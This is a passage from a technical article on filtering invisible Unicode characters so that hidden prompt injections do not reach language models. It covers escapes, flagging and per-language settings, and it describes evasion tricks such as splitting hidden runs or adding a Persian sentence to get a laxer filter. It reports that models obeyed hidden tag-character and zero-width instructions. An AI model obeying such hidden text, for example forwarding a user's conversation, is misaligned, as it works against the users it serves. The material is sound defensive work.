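A detector can also use a copy with the stateful controls and tags written out. The lookalike test does not replace removing invisible characters. *No Tokenizer, Still a Gap* (2026), a study of hidden watermarks in 40 languages, tested a version of skeleton mapping that kept invisible characters, and every inserted watermark survived it. The Unicode Consortium's definition of the mapping includes a step that removes these characters, but developers who use only the table of lookalikes will miss it.

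#### Visible escapes

An escape replaces an invisible character with a readable code, such as `[U+200C]` for ZWNJ, so a reviewer can see where each character was. *Unvalidated Trust* recommends escapes in code and database queries that a model generates, with explicit confirmation before the system releases them.

Escapes clutter Persian prose. An article with 200 ZWNJs would gain 1,400 characters, and each code would sit in the middle of a word. The Unicode Consortium suggests that editors instead draw a thin vertical bar where the ZWNJ is, and preferably omit the bar when the ZWNJ has its expected effect, so that a person notices only the odd ones. A mark that exists only on the screen can't help a model, because the model's input is code points.

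Escapes may help an attack. When Graves told models which invisible code points were present and gave them a tool for running code, Claude Opus 4 followed every instruction written in tag characters, and GPT-5.2 followed about 70% of those written in zero-width characters. A long row of escapes gives the model much the same information. A filter can more safely replace the row with a short label, such as "96 invisible characters removed", and keep the details in a log for people.

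#### Flagging and rejection

A filter can easily flag long runs of invisible characters. Ordinary text seldom has more than two in a row (the rainbow flag emoji has two), apart from the six tag characters in a listed flag and the characters that close nested isolates. A message hidden in a single run is much longer, but an attacker who knows the threshold can split it into shorter runs.

Checking the density of invisible characters catches some split messages. It works well for English, where nearly any invisible character outside an emoji is unusual, but badly for Persian, where 1.5% of the characters are legitimate ZWNJs. The number of characters that the context-aware filter deletes is a better measure. It should be close to zero for both a carefully typed Persian article and a plain English one, and it is in the dozens for an English page with a hidden sentence.

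False alarms matter because people respond by turning warnings off. The Unicode Consortium advises editors against highlighting every character that resembles an ASCII letter, since people who write in other scripts would get too many warnings. If they turned the warnings off, they would lose them where they help most, because they are also the people most likely to type a look-alike by accident.

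A filter should reject a page only in the clearest cases. A paragraph of tag characters has no ordinary use, so a system could reasonably quarantine the page and distrust its visible text too. Rejecting every page that contains a directional isolate would be unfair, because applications insert isolates without telling their users. Rejecting a page also leaves a gap in the model's answer, which the system should tell the user about.

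#### Settings for each language

When the developer knows the language in advance, settings specific to that language give better results than general rules. A Persian news service can permit ZWNJ generously and delete nearly all variation selectors, while a Japanese registry can permit variation selectors generously and delete nearly all ZWNJs. Tamil text needs a joiner in only one ordinary sequence, so a Tamil setting could delete nearly all other joiners.

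Web pages are less predictable. Language detection often fails on short or mixed passages, and an attacker can add a Persian sentence to an English page to get the more permissive setting. Rules that examine the letters next to each joiner avoid this problem, because they reject a ZWNJ between two English letters even if the page also contains Persian. Language settings are therefore most useful as an additional restriction.

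### Which copy to use for what

For most tasks, a system would store the original text, run its detectors on both the original and the stripped copy, and give the model the context-filtered text. If the model has to edit a document, the system should apply only the model's changes to the original, so that the filter's deletions don't reach the saved file.

Keeping the original also preserves marks that its publisher added deliberately. Li and colleagues hide groups of invisible characters in documents so that the owner can later test whether a company trained a model on the documents. The filter would delete most of these characters from an English text without changing its meaning, but if a company trained on the filtered copy, the owner would lose the evidence.

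### Instructions in visible text

No character filter stops instructions in visible text. If a page says "forward this conversation to the following address" in ordinary letters, the filter passes the sentence unchanged because every character is legitimate. White text on a white background also gets through, because the colour is set in the page's formatting and the filter checks only characters.

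Some developers say that their cleaning tools have limits. Metere doesn't promise a complete defence against prompt injection, and in the documentation for disarm, a library that removes invisible characters and replaces look-alikes, the developers don't promise to stop any class of attack. Guo and Wei recommend combining character cleaning with removing hidden page elements, using prompts that tie each claim to a source, and choosing websites cautiously. An agent that can delete an inbox also needs a limit outside the model, such as requiring the user to confirm each deletion.
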